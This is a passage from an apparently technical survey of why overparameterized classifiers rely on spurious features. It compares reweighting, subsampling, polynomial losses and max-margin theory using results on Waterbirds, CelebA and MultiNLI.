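which is worse than guessing. The other half of the theorem concerns a model with no noise features, a majority fraction of exactly 1 − 1/2001, a core variance of 1 and a spurious variance of 0. As both the majority and the minority grow without limit, the reweighted classifier has a worst-group error below 1/4.

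The proof of the first half begins by bounding how many majority examples the smallest separator can memorize. This separator cannot have a larger norm than the spurious-only one from Proposition 1. Each memorized majority example adds at least 0.81 to its squared norm, in units of $1/\sigma^2_{\mathrm{noise}}$. The squared norm of the spurious-only separator is 6.8 per minority example in the same units, so the smallest separator can memorize at most about 8.4 majority examples for every minority example. With 2,000 majority examples per minority example, this is about 0.4 percent of the majority, which the proof rounds up to 0.5 percent.

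On the remaining 99.5 percent of the majority, the core and spurious features together have to produce a positive output. If *s* is the standard deviation of the output due to noise in these two features, the average output must be about 2.5*s* above zero. The core feature can supply at most 1*s* of this, because its noise is at least as large as its signal, so the spurious feature must supply at least 1.5*s*. On a minority example, the spurious feature contributes the same amount with the opposite sign, and the average output is at most 1*s* − 1.5*s* = −0.5*s*. A classifier with an average output of −0.5*s* is wrong on about 69 percent of minority examples.

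Without noise features, the classifier has only two weights and cannot memorize anything. Reweighting gives the majority and minority groups equal influence, so their opposing effects on the spurious weight cancel. With unlimited data, the loss is lowest at a core weight of $2/\sigma^2_{\mathrm{core}}$ and a spurious weight of zero, which gives an error of 16 percent in every group. With finite data, the estimated weights scatter around these values with a variance proportional to $1/(p_{\mathrm{maj}}(1 - p_{\mathrm{maj}}))$, which is about 2,000 at this imbalance. A small model therefore needs a lot of data before reweighting makes it a good classifier.

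The contrast between the theorem's two halves appears only under reweighting. Standard training with the same two features would rely heavily on the spurious one. At 2,000 to 1, the attribute shifts the log-odds of the label by ln 2,000, or about 7.6, and the best two-weight classifier for the unweighted data gets 99.7 percent of minority examples wrong. The theorem therefore does not support the idea that larger models do more harm under standard training, which agrees with the 2020 controls on real images.

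### A worked example

A simpler calculation, which is not in the 2020 paper, shows roughly where the preference switches between the core and spurious features at less extreme imbalances. It assumes noise vectors at exact right angles, a core variance of 1 and a spurious variance of 0. It counts only the squared weight norm needed for memorization, measured per training example in units of $1/\sigma^2_{\mathrm{noise}}$. The minority share is *p*.

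A spurious-only separator with weight *w* gives each majority example a margin of *w* and each minority example a margin of −*w*. Noise has to supply the remaining 1 − *w* and 1 + *w*, so the average cost is

$$(1-p)(1-w)^2 + p(1+w)^2$$

This is lowest at *w* = 1 − 2*p*, where it equals 4*p*(1 − *p*). With a core-only separator, the margin from the core feature varies from example to example, and noise has to make up the shortfall wherever that margin is below 1. The average squared shortfall reaches its minimum of about 0.46 at a weight of about 0.68. This minimum doesn't depend on *p*, because the core feature is equally noisy in every group.

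When the minority share is 10 percent, the spurious-only separator has the lower objective value of the two, at 0.36. When the share is 20 percent, its value rises to 0.64, which is above the other separator's. The two values are equal near 13 percent.

The true solution mixes both features, because each can reduce the memorization that the other still requires. At a minority share of 10 percent, the mix that needs the least memorization has a core weight of about 0.56 and a spurious weight of about 0.68. Its memorization is only 0.22 per example, well below that of either feature alone. The table gives the solution's error on new minority examples at three minority shares.

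| Minority share | Cost, spurious only | Cost, core only | Minority error of the cheapest mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.36 | 0.46 | 58% |
| 13.3% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 50% |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.46 | 39% |

In this example, the crossover near 13 percent is about where the classifier stops doing worse than chance on the minority. The classifier still uses the spurious feature beyond that point. Its error falls gradually as the minority share grows, and even at a 20 percent share it is more than twice the 16 percent that the core feature alone would give.

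The 58 percent is close to the 55 percent that large models reached in the 2020 simulations, which had a minority share of 10 percent and nearly the same noise. This gives the max-margin account some support, but the best classifier for the unweighted data comes at least as close, at about 54 percent.

The example also shows that "memorizing fewer examples" is shorthand for a smaller norm. At a minority share of 15 percent, the smallest-norm spurious-only separator memorizes 15 percent of the examples by the γ² = 0.9 definition, and the smallest-norm core-only one memorizes about 20 percent. Yet the core-only separator has the lower scaled squared norm, 0.46 against 0.51. A spurious-only separator falls far short on every minority example, and the squared norm grows with the square of the shortfall, so a few large corrections can add more to it than many small ones.

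### Constants, linearity and the noisy core feature

The theorem requires the majority to outnumber the minority 2,000 to 1, far more than in the experiments it is meant to explain, where the ratio is 19 to 1 in Waterbirds and 9 to 1 in the synthetic data. Some of this gap comes from setting the error at two-thirds. The same steps give an error above one-half at a ratio of about 400 to 1, and the worked example suggests that solving directly for the best mix lowers the ratio needed to about 6.5 to 1.

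The proof also assumes that every pair of noise vectors has a dot product below $\sigma^2_{\mathrm{noise}}/n^6$. A typical dot product is $\sigma^2_{\mathrm{noise}}/\sqrt{N}$, so the number of noise features, *N*, would have to exceed roughly $n^{12}$, which is more than 10⁶³ for the smallest dataset allowed. This assumption makes the proof easier, but simulations of the same linear model showed high worst-group error at ordinary sizes. The theorem is best read as showing that the effect can occur, without establishing when it will.

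Linearity is a more serious restriction, although the step from training to maximum margin does extend beyond linear models. *Position* (2026), an essay on research methods in machine learning, notes this and uses the step as an example of a theoretical idea with detectable effects in real networks. Lyu and Li proved a version for homogeneous networks, in which scaling all the weights by a factor scales the output by a power of that factor. They also observed that margins kept growing after the training error reached zero on the image sets MNIST and CIFAR. Xu and colleagues point out that homogeneity rules out bias terms, which most networks have. Soudry and colleagues note that the result also depends on the optimizer, and that adaptive methods such as Adam can lead to a different solution.

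Even when a network maximizes its margin, the two norm bounds do not carry over. They assume fixed features, each with a single weight, so that using the bird requires no more norm per unit of output than using the background. A deep network must learn both features from pixels, and detecting bird shapes may require a very different norm from detecting water. The 2020 Waterbirds experiment is closest to the theory because it used a linear classifier on fixed features, with a penalty of only 10⁻⁹. The CelebA networks are much further from it. They learned their own features, and Sagawa and colleagues trained them for 50 passes through the data with an ordinary L2 penalty.

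The argument also depends on the core feature being noisier than the spurious one. If the core feature in the linear model had no noise, a core weight of 1 would separate the data without memorization, with a squared norm of 1 regardless of dataset size. A separator that used only the spurious feature would still have to memorize every minority example, and each one would add to its norm. In a large dataset, the max-margin classifier would then rely almost entirely on the core feature, and the theorem's conclusion would fail.

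The assumption that the core feature is noisy is hard to justify for photographs, since a bird's shape determines its label almost perfectly, at least for a human observer. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption need not hold. They suggest that a core feature could instead be accurate but complex, so that a model needs weights with a larger norm to use it.

### Geometric skew

In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) set out to explain reliance on a spurious feature without this assumption. They considered only tasks in which the core features predict the label perfectly, a linear classifier can use them, and the spurious feature takes two values and is related to the core features only through the label.

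In the simplest such task, the core feature equals the label and the spurious feature equals the attribute, so the data consist of four distinct points, one for each group. The max-margin classifier does not use the spurious feature, however rare the minority points are, because repeating a point does not change which boundary has the widest margin. Some other property of real data must therefore explain the failure.

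Nagarajan and colleagues found a candidate in how the required norm grows with the amount of data. They passed MNIST images of handwritten digits through 50,000 random features and fitted a max-margin classifier to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The more images they included, the larger the norm had to be. They suspect this is because larger samples contain more unusual and difficult examples, but they observed the pattern rather than deriving it.

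If this pattern holds, a small minority is cheap to fit and the whole dataset is expensive. Let $w_{\mathrm{all}}$ be the smallest core-only classifier that gives every example a margin of at least 1, and $w_{\min}$ the smallest that does so for the minority examples. Geometric skew is the gap between their norms, and κ measures it:

$$\kappa = \frac{\|w_{\min}\|}{\|w_{\mathrm{all}}\|}$$

A small κ means a strong skew. For a spurious feature with values 1 and −1, their theorem gives the following bounds on its weight in the max-margin classifier, leaving out small correction terms:

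$$1 - 2\sqrt{\kappa} \ \leq\ w_{\mathrm{spu}} \ \leq\ \frac{1}{\kappa} - 1$$

The lower bound follows from comparing two ways of fitting the data. A spurious weight of 1 gives every majority example the margin it needs. It also lowers the margin of each minority example by 1, which $2w_{\min}$ can make up, so this solution has a norm of roughly $2\|w_{\min}\|$. (The argument requires that the minority classifier not misclassify majority examples. Adding that constraint barely changed the norms on MNIST and CIFAR10.) A max-margin classifier with a smaller spurious weight has to get the remaining margin of $1 - w_{\mathrm{spu}}$ from the core features on all examples, which requires a norm of at least $(1 - w_{\mathrm{spu}})\|w_{\mathrm{all}}\|$. Its norm can't exceed that of the first solution, so a small κ forces the spurious weight towards 1. Flipping the spurious attribute then lowers the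 margin by about 2, enough to turn a correct answer into a wrong one. When κ is close to 1, the upper bound forces the weight towards zero.

Instead of a noisy core feature, the theorem assumes that fitting more examples takes a larger norm, which is a weaker assumption. The 2020 linear model satisfies it by construction, since the norm of its core-only solution grows with every example that needs memorizing. In this sense, the geometric skew argument is more general. The minority classifier can still amount to memorization, because a small-norm solution that fits a few dozen examples may not work on new ones.

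Experiments supported the prediction. On the MNIST task, Nagarajan and colleagues added a spurious feature about a tenth as large as the rest of the input and reversed its correlation with the label at test time. The max-margin classifier's accuracy fell steadily as they strengthened the correlation in training. A similar task with two classes of CIFAR10  produced much the same result. They also drew colored lines on CIFAR10 images so that half the training images had the pattern assigned to their class. A ResNet lost at least 10 points of accuracy when that correlation was absent at test time.

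In another experiment, they tinted photographs of cats and dogs blue or green independently of the label, with only about 20 green images among 18,000. Accuracy on green test images was still at least 20 points lower. They attribute this to a hidden spurious feature, the difference between the blue and green channels, which looks like the original photograph in a blue image and like its negative in a green one. A rule that uses it to classify the animal therefore works on the majority and fails on the minority. The drop in accuracy was smaller when they made 10 percent of the training images green.

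The evidence is weaker for deep networks than for linear classifiers, because a network has no equally clear notion of margin or norm. Nagarajan and colleagues instead measured how far the weights moved from their initial values during training. This distance grew with dataset size on MNIST and for a ResNet trained on CIFAR10 at a fixed learning rate, but it leveled off when they used Adam with a decaying rate. They describe their results as neutral on the role of overparameterization. Geometric skew explains why a model that fits every training example would use a spurious feature, but the theorem does not compare models of different sizes.

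Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, come closer to addressing the question of size. In their linear model, the core feature equals the label exactly, the spurious feature equals the attribute multiplied by a factor *B*, and all other features are noise. With *B* = 10, a spurious weight of 0.1 has as much effect on the output as a core weight of 1 but adds only a hundredth as much to the squared norm. This reduction can offset the norm added by fitting the minority examples through the noise features.

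They trained such a model with 300 features on 1,000 examples, 90 percent of which were from the majority. It fitted the training set perfectly, but its test accuracy was about 90 percent on the majority and about 30 percent on the minority. They also proved that the max-margin classifier relies more on the spurious feature than on the core one when *B* is large enough, the minority is less than a tenth of the data, and the number of features exceeds a multiple of the minority count times log 3*n*.

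This can happen with fewer features than training examples, and Puli and colleagues conclude that overparameterization is not necessary. That conclusion depends on how overparameterization is defined. Their model has fewer parameters than examples, but it reaches zero training error because the core feature alone separates the data. The effect also requires enough noise features to fit the minority. Without them, the data reduce to four points again and the max-margin classifier uses only the core feature. The effect in this model therefore depends on the capacity to memorize the minority, which can be far smaller than the capacity to memorize the whole dataset.

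Nagarajan and colleagues also identified a source of reliance on the spurious feature that involves no memorization, which they call statistical skew. In the four-point task, the max-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature, but gradient descent gives it weight early in training, when the majority dominates the average loss, and then removes that weight extremely slowly. By their formulas for the exponential loss, with a majority fraction of 0.95, the spurious weight is about 24 percent of the core weight at training time 1,000 and still about 11 percent at time 1,000,000.

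An experiment to isolate this effect in neural networks started with a dataset in which the spurious feature and the label agreed exactly half the time, then duplicated the images where they agreed until these outnumbered the rest ten to one. Duplicates don't change the geometry of the data, yet networks trained on the enlarged set relied more on the spurious feature, on both MNIST and CIFAR10.

In the four-point task, reweighting the groups to have equal total weight removes the statistical skew, because the majority no longer dominates the loss. It doesn't affect the geometric skew in the limit of long training, because the max-margin classifier stays the same. For the large reweighted models of 2020, geometric skew is therefore the more plausible of the two explanations.

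## Reweighting, subsampling and the limits of interpolation, 2020 to 2023

The max-margin analysis explains why reweighting fails on large models. Subsampling also gives the groups equal influence, by discarding examples from the larger groups until each is as small as the smallest, yet it worked on large models when Sagawa and colleagues tried it in 2020. The max-margin analysis left this difference as a practical puzzle.

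### Training on a twentieth of the data

Subsampling leaves 56 images per group in Waterbirds and 1,387 in CelebA, or 4.6 and 3.4 percent of the two training sets. Sagawa and colleagues minimized the ordinary average loss on these images. On both datasets and on the synthetic data, larger models now had lower worst-group error as well as lower average error. On CelebA, a large subsampled model beat the best small model trained on everything:

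| CelebA model | Training | Average error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | reweighting, all images | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| Large | subsampling, 3.4% of images | 11.1% | 15.1% |

Sagawa and colleagues explain the difference by how much each model must memorize. The examples that a model relying on the core feature must memorize are mostly from the majority. Reweighting keeps all of them in the training set, whereas subsampling removes most of them without changing the number of minority examples that a spurious-only model must memorize. In the worked example above, equal groups raise the cost of the spurious-only separator to 1 per example, compared with 0.46 for the core-only one, and the lowest-cost mix gives the spurious feature no weight.

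The result is consistent with this account, but also with the rival explanation. Once the groups are equal in size, the attribute no longer predicts the label, so the data no longer favor the spurious feature, whether or not the model tends to memorize fewer examples. The rival explanation, that large models return to the preference they would have under standard training, also predicts that subsampling will work, because subsampling changes that preference.

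### How weights lose their effect during training

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, had already observed the effect of reweighting fade as ordinary networks trained. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, split evenly between the two classes, and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labeled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, they could not distinguish the results of most weightings from those of unweighted training.

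The differently weighted networks also agreed on individual images. For a typical test image, 82 percent of the 17 weightings led to the same label. Among networks that differed only in their random starting point, the figure was 78 percent. The comparison is slightly unfair because Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over nine networks for each weighting, which removes some randomness. Even so, the weights are unlikely to have had a large effect.

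The effect of reweighting faded slowly. Practitioners usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes over the data, but on a paraphrase recognition task, the most extreme weightings needed more than 100 passes to settle. Reweighting may therefore work in practice because people stop training early. Xu and colleagues later gave a reason why it also works for small models. When a linear model cannot separate the data, the loss on the inseparable part has a minimum at finite parameter values, and its location depends on how much each example counts.

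An L2 penalty restored some of the effect of reweighting in Byrd and Lipton's networks, while dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. They suggest that the penalty stops the network's weights from growing so large that only the smallest margins matter. Dropout does not limit the size of the weights. L2 regularization is an awkward remedy because the influence of the group weights then depends on a penalty with no obvious relation to group sizes. Batch normalization, which rescales the activations inside a network, also preserved some of the effect in a ResNet, but Byrd and Lipton could not establish why.

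When Byrd and Lipton instead removed images from one class, the network assigned more test images to the other class, and weighting the loss did not undo the shift. The final classifier therefore depended on the contents of the training set but not on the weights. They tried several architectures but did not compare them by size, and their experiments had no spurious attribute.

### Balancing the four benchmarks

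Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared the two kinds of balancing on all four benchmarks. They fine-tuned ResNet50 on the images and BERT on the text, tried 50 combinations of settings for each method, and repeated each five times. Their version of reweighting changes how often training draws an example, instead of multiplying its loss. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. The last column is the average when they chose only among models trained without early stopping and with a weak L2 penalty.

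| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average | Average, weak regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 | 64.1 |
| Reweighting | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 | 66.4 |
| Subsampling | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 | 77.3 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 | 70.2 |

With careful tuning, reweighting and subsampling do about equally well. Under weak regularization, reweighting loses 12 points and subsampling loses 1.5. Standard training also loses 9.4 points, so the fading effect of the weights can't explain all of reweighting's drop. Reweighting's lead over standard training shrinks from 4.9 points to 2.3, while subsampling's lead grows from 5.3 to 13.2. This roughly matches what the max-margin analysis predicts, although these networks are far more complicated than the ones it covers.

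Standard training also does much better than in the 2019 experiments, where its worst-group accuracy on CelebA was below 50 percent. Idrissi and colleagues chose every model by its worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, standard training lost 15.6 points and subsampling lost 10.4. Many of the gains that papers attribute to a training method may come from how the models were chosen.

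Early-stopped reweighting can also resemble subsampling because training ends before the model has seen every example in the larger groups. A sampler that draws equally from the four groups of CelebA repeats the few images of blond men many times before it reaches all the images of non-blond women. In one pass of 162,770 draws, it draws each image of a blond man about 29 times on average, but it draws only about 43 percent of the images of non-blond women at least once. That share is above 80 percent by the end of the third pass, so the resemblance is brief.

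Subsampling is not always the best choice. On MultiNLI it trails group DRO by nine points. Only about 7 percent of the sentence pairs contain a negation word, so the spurious feature does not help on most of the data. Yet equalizing the six groups discards over 95 percent of the dataset. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that losing this data outweighs the benefit of removing such a mild correlation. Subsampling to equalize only the classes did worse still, at 51.2 percent on CivilComments. Resampling the classes without discarding data averaged 76.2 percent across the benchmarks, although LaBonte and colleagues later found that it can collapse in long training.

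A linear simulation in the same paper used a core feature that separated the classes almost without error on its own, unlike the noisy core feature that the 2020 proof required. The spurious feature had four times the scale of the core feature, and the model had 1,200 noise features. Under standard training, the model still relied on the spurious feature and memorized the minority examples. With subsampling, it relied on the core feature. Reweighting had the same effect, but only if training stopped at the right moment.

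### Losses that preserve the weights

Reweighting fades because the logistic loss falls exponentially at large margins, so a weight *c* only lowers the margin by a fixed amount. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, replaced this exponential tail with a polynomial one. Beyond a chosen point, their loss falls like 1/*m*^α, where *m* is the margin and α is a positive constant. A weight then acts differently:

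$$\frac{c}{m^{\alpha}} = \frac{1}{\left(m / c^{1/\alpha}\right)^{\alpha}}$$

It divides the margin by $c^{1/\alpha}$ instead of subtracting from it. With α = 1, an example with a weight of 62 counts as if its margin were 62 times smaller, however large the margins become. Wang and colleagues proved that, on linearly separable data, gradient descent with this loss converges to the direction

$$\arg\min_{\|w\|=1}\ \sum_i \frac{c_i}{\left(y^{(i)}(w \cdot x^{(i)})\right)^{\alpha}}$$

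among the classifiers that get every training example right. The weights $c_i$ remain in the formula, so they affect the final classifier even though it interpolates.

Their second theorem shows that this can lower test error. The data form two clusters, one per class, in a space with many more dimensions than there are training examples. One class has τ times as many training examples as the other, while the test set has equal numbers of each. If the clusters are far enough apart, setting α = 1 and weighting the smaller class by about τ³ makes the test error tend to zero as the dimension and sample size grow. In the same setting, the max-margin classifier has a test error of at least one-eighth when the imbalance is severe.

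The cube is surprising because the usual correction for an imbalance of τ is a weight of τ. In high dimensions the examples are nearly orthogonal, and the classifier is a sum of them, each multiplied by its own coefficient. An example's margin *m* is then roughly proportional to its coefficient. Gradient descent increases that coefficient in proportion to the slope of the loss, *c*/*m*², where *c* is the example's weight, so the coefficient ends up roughly proportional to the cube root of *c*. A rare example therefore needs a weight of τ³ to contribute τ times as much as a common one.

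In their experiments, Wang and colleagues trained fixed networks past zero training error. For CelebA, they used 2 percent of the training data, which left 33 images in the smallest group, and tested on 180 images from each group. With the cross-entropy loss (the usual loss for classification, with an exponential tail), test accuracy was 79.6 percent without weights, 79.3 percent with weights and 78.7 percent with squared weights. With the polynomial loss, it was 78.5 percent without weights, 80.7 percent with weights and 82.7 percent with squared weights. The weights had an effect only with the polynomial loss, as the theory predicts.

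Worst-group accuracy gives a less favorable picture of the new loss:

| Method on the reduced CelebA | Worst-group accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 43.1% | 2.9 |
| Polynomial loss, tuned weights | 53.3% | 1.5 |
| Cross-entropy with group DRO | 60.4% | 2.4 |
| Polynomial loss with group DRO | 66.5% | 1.9 |
| Cross-entropy with subsampling | 72.1% | 8.6 |

Subsampling has the highest mean although it trains on only 132 images. Its results vary widely between runs, so its lead over the polynomial loss with group DRO could be chance. Its lead of almost 19 points over the polynomial loss alone is less likely to be. Restoring the effect of the weights helps an interpolating network, but here it did not match subsampling, which is simpler.

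The theorem of Wang and colleagues covers unequal classes and has no spurious feature. Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022), in *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*, added one. They studied the vector-scaling loss, which Kini and colleagues had proposed in 2021. For an example with margin *m* in group *g*, it is

$$\ell = \omega_g \log\left(1 + e^{-\Delta_g m + \iota_g}\right)$$

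The weight ω and the additive term ι shift the margin by at most a constant, so their effect on the final direction disappears. The factor Δ has a lasting effect because it multiplies the margin. A smaller Δ for the minority makes the minority's loss fall more slowly, so training continues to enlarge its margins relative to those of the majority.

In their model, the inputs are Gaussian with a core mean $\mu_c$ that follows the label and a spurious mean $\mu_s$ that follows the attribute. The majority is τ times as large as the minority. There are *n* examples in *d* dimensions, with *d* larger than a multiple of *n*² log *n*. Let $R_+$ be the sum of the squared lengths of the two means, $R_-$ the core one minus the spurious one, and *Q*(*t*) the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds *t*. If each group's Δ is proportional to its share of the data, with matching values of ω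 and ι, and the core mean is at least as long as the spurious one, then with high probability

$$\mathrm{Err}_{\mathrm{wg}} \leq Q\!\left(\frac{c\,R_+}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where *c* is a constant. The imbalance τ does not appear in this bound. If both groups have the same Δ, no choice of the other two terms prevents

$$\mathrm{Err}_{\mathrm{wg}} \geq Q\!\left(c' R_+ \sqrt{\frac{n}{d}}\left(\frac{1}{\tau} + \frac{R_-}{R_+} + \text{a small term}\right)\right)$$

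When the two means have the same length, $R_-$ is zero. A large τ then makes the argument of *Q* small, and the error need not vanish as the dimension grows.

The sum of examples again explains the result. Without the Δ factors, every example has about the same coefficient. The spurious parts of the majority and minority examples point in opposite directions, and the majority's total is larger because it has more examples. Setting Δ by group size gives each minority example a coefficient τ times as large, so the two totals roughly cancel. Subsampling cancels them by making the groups the same size.

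In this setting, the inputs contain so much noise that each example's own noise supplies most of its margin. By the definition used in the 2020 proof, the classifier memorizes essentially every example, in both the majority and the minority, with or without the Δ factors. Yet its reliance on the spurious feature differs greatly depending on whether those factors are present, so a preference for memorizing fewer examples cannot explain that reliance, at least in this model.

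Behnia and colleagues also ran a simulation with 200 examples and a growing number of dimensions. The worst-group error fell towards zero only with the Δ factors. However, the signal $R_+$ also grew with the dimension, in proportion to $d^{0.6}$. With a fixed signal, their upper bound gets worse as *d* increases, because every added dimension brings more noise. The simulation shows that a suitable loss can work in very high dimensions, but it provides little evidence about the effect of enlarging a model on fixed data.

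### When discarding data helps

Standard learning theory does not explain why a model can do better with less data. It bounds the error of the worst classifier that fits the training set, and removing examples can only enlarge the set of classifiers that fit. In *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) instead studied the position of the max-margin classifier. This position depends only on the outermost examples of each class, so they used extreme value theory, the branch of probability that describes the largest and smallest values in a sample.

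Their simplest case has two classes on a line, with the same shape and different centers. The max-margin threshold lies halfway between the closest examples of the two classes. If the distribution has tails, as a Gaussian does, a larger sample tends to contain points further from its center. The most extreme of 1,057 Gaussian draws is typically about 3.1 standard deviations out, and the most extreme of 56 is about 2.1. The larger class therefore pushes the threshold about half a standard deviation towards the smaller one, which misclassifies more of the smaller class. Subsampling the larger class to the size of the smaller one makes both extend equally far from their centers and returns the threshold to the middle.

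A uniform distribution has no tails, so once a sample is reasonably large, its most extreme value lies near a fixed edge. More data barely moves that value, so the threshold stays near the middle even without subsampling. Discarding data brings no systematic benefit, and Chaudhuri and colleagues proved that it makes the result worse with a probability that does not shrink to zero as the samples grow.

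Unequal groups change the classifier's direction instead of its threshold. Suppose each class contains a large group and a small one whose centers differ only along the spurious feature, by a distance of 2‖ψ‖. If the large group extends further from its center than the small one does by more than this distance, it surrounds the small group. The max-margin classifier then converges to the one trained without the small group, and Chaudhuri and colleagues proved that subsampling gives a lower worst-group error in this case. If the difference in extent shrinks to zero relative to the distance between centers, as it does for uniformly distributed groups, the classifier converges to the one that uses only the core feature.

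In this account, the minority examples lie inside the region that the majority already occupies, so a classifier that separates the majority groups also classifies them correctly without memorizing them. This holds only if the two centers are closer together than the difference in reach, which is about one standard deviation for groups of 1,057 and 56. A spurious feature this weak would misidentify the attribute about 31 percent of the time. The 2020 theory needs one that almost always identifies it correctly, so the two explanations apply to different data.

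Chaudhuri and colleagues tested their account on a ResNet50 they had fine-tuned with standard training. They retrained its last layer on a subsampled dataset, first with all 2,048 features and then with only the four principal components that explain about 99 percent of the variance.

| Dataset | Features | Worst-group accuracy, standard training | Worst-group accuracy, subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
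| Waterbirds | 2,048 | 63% | 88% |
| Waterbirds | 4 | 66% | 89% |
| CelebA | 2,048 | 36% | 83% |
| CelebA | 4 | 40% | 83% |

Subsampling improved a linear classifier with four inputs by 23 points on Waterbirds and 43 on CelebA, even though such a classifier can memorize almost no individual images. The features came from a network that had already trained on the full dataset and may have memorized parts of it, so the test does not fully exclude memorization. The result does agree with the 2020 control, in which small models also did badly under standard training. The direct evidence for tails is weak, consisting of histograms of the leading features that did not look uniform. On CelebA, subsampling also lowered average accuracy by four or five points.

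### A limit on every interpolating rule

Of these studies, only the 2020 subsampling experiments were designed to compare networks of different sizes. Byrd and Lipton, Idrissi and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues examined the effects of the weights, the loss, the regularization or the length of training. Their results concern interpolation, which a sufficiently large network can be trained to reach or to stop short of. The theory of Chaudhuri and colleagues, which assumes that the classifier separates its training data, does not compare sizes either.

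Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, asked whether some cleverer rule could interpolate and still ignore the spurious feature. Their setting has two training environments, such as two hospitals, and the learner knows which environment each example came from. In both environments, the inputs follow

$$x \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_c + y\theta\mu_s,\ \sigma^2 I)$$

where the core direction $\mu_c$ and the spurious direction $\mu_s$ are at right angles. The number θ lies between −1 and 1 and sets how the spurious direction relates to the label. At 1 it agrees with the label, at 0 it is unrelated, and at −1 it is reversed. The first environment has $N_1$ examples with θ = 1, and the second has $N_2$ examples with another value, θ₂. The robust error of a classifier is its highest error over all values of θ from −1 to 1.

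A classifier interpolates with normalized margin γ if every training example satisfies

$$\frac{y(w \cdot x)}{\|w\|} > \gamma\sqrt{\sigma^2 d}$$

The theorem holds for any sample sizes above 65 and any positive γ up to $1/(4\sqrt{N})$, where *N* is the total number of examples, as long as θ₂ is not too negative. For any such choice, there are signal strengths, a noise level and a dimension for which three statements hold, each with a probability of at least 99 percent. First, the average of the examples, each multiplied by its label, interpolates with a margin above $1/(4\sqrt{N})$. Second, a two-stage algorithm finds a classifier with a robust error as close to zero as desired. Third, every learning rule whose classifier interpolates with margin γ has a robust error of at least one-half.

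A good interpolating classifier exists, since the one that points along $\mu_c$ separates the training data and ignores the spurious direction. The failure arises because, in so many dimensions, a limited sample contains too little information for any rule to distinguish this classifier from the other separators.

The proof first shows that any part of the classifier outside the span of the training examples has almost no effect on its predictions. The rest is a linear combination of those examples. To fit the first environment with a margin, the coefficients of its examples must have a positive sum, which gives the classifier a component along the spurious direction. If θ₂ is zero or positive, fitting the second environment cannot cancel this component. When the spurious signal is strong enough relative to the core signal, the classifier aligns with the spurious direction at least as much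 as with the core direction, and its accuracy is no better than chance when the correlation is reversed.

The two-stage algorithm avoids this by giving up interpolation. It splits the data in half and uses the first half to compute one classifier per environment. On the second half, it fits only two coefficients for combining these classifiers, under the constraint that examples with a positive label get the same average score in both environments. If θ₂ is 0, this constraint makes the first classifier's coefficient close to 0. If θ₂ is one-half, the first classifier's coefficient is −1/2 times the second's. The combined classifier still has as many weights as there are input dimensions but no longer fits all the training examples, so the obstacle in this setting is interpolation rather than the number of parameters.

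The theorem does not apply to subsampling for a similar reason. A large model trained on a subsample fits every example it sees, but it need not fit the discarded ones. The CelebA model with an average test error of 11.1 percent probably misclassified many of the images that Sagawa and colleagues had removed, and so did not interpolate the full training set.

The condition on θ₂ matters for how far the result extends. It requires

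$$\theta_2 > -\frac{N_1\gamma}{\sqrt{288\,N_2}}$$

In Waterbirds and similar benchmarks, the spurious feature is reversed in the minority groups, which corresponds to θ₂ = −1. Even at the largest margin the theorem allows, θ₂ = −1 meets the theorem's condition only if the first environment is more than about 4,600 times as large as the second. The theorem is therefore consistent with the positive result of Behnia and colleagues, where the minority is reversed and the core signal is at least as strong as the spurious one. In that setting, an interpolating rule can use the minority examples to cancel the spurious direction.

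In simulations with 800 examples at θ = 1 and 100 at θ = 0, Wald and colleagues tested group DRO and four methods that penalize differences between environments. In low dimensions, these methods had much better robust accuracy than standard training. As the dimension grew, all of them reached perfect training accuracy and their advantage shrank. The two-stage algorithm did not interpolate and kept its robust accuracy.

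Their Waterbirds test used the same kind of linear classifier on random features as the 2020 experiments. They treated the two backgrounds as the environments and measured the gap in the false negative rate, the share of one class of bird that the classifier misses. With ordinary training, a penalty on this gap worked while the model was too small to fit the data, but stopped working from about 1,000 features, where the model began to interpolate. In a two-stage version, the same penalty reduced the gap by about 20 percent on average, regardless of the number of features. This gain is modest, covers only one of the two classes, and does not show how the method would affect worst-group error.

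## Larger models under standard training, and what their last layer hides, 2021 to 2025

Reweighting, subsampling and group DRO all need group labels, which most training data lacks. For people who use standard training, the main question is whether a larger network will do worse on rare groups. The 2020 control suggested it would not, but covered only a ResNet10 and a linear classifier on random features. Pham and colleagues extended the comparison to networks in common use.

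### Depth, width and pretraining

They fine-tuned pretrained ResNets with 18, 34, 101 and 152 layers, VGG networks (an older image architecture) of four depths, and MobileNets (small networks for phones) of several widths. They also varied the width of ResNet18 and the depth and width of BERT. With ResNet and BERT, they repeated the comparison from random starting weights. They trained every network in a series with the same settings until average training accuracy was at or near 100 percent. The table shows how worst-group error changed as the networks grew.

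| Starting weights | Waterbirds | CelebA (hair and lipstick tasks) | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | fell | flat | fell |
| Random | flat | flat | flat |

The largest reported gain was on Waterbirds, where a pretrained ResNet152's worst-group error was about 18 points lower than a pretrained ResNet18's. Pham and colleagues advise people without group labels to use larger pretrained models.

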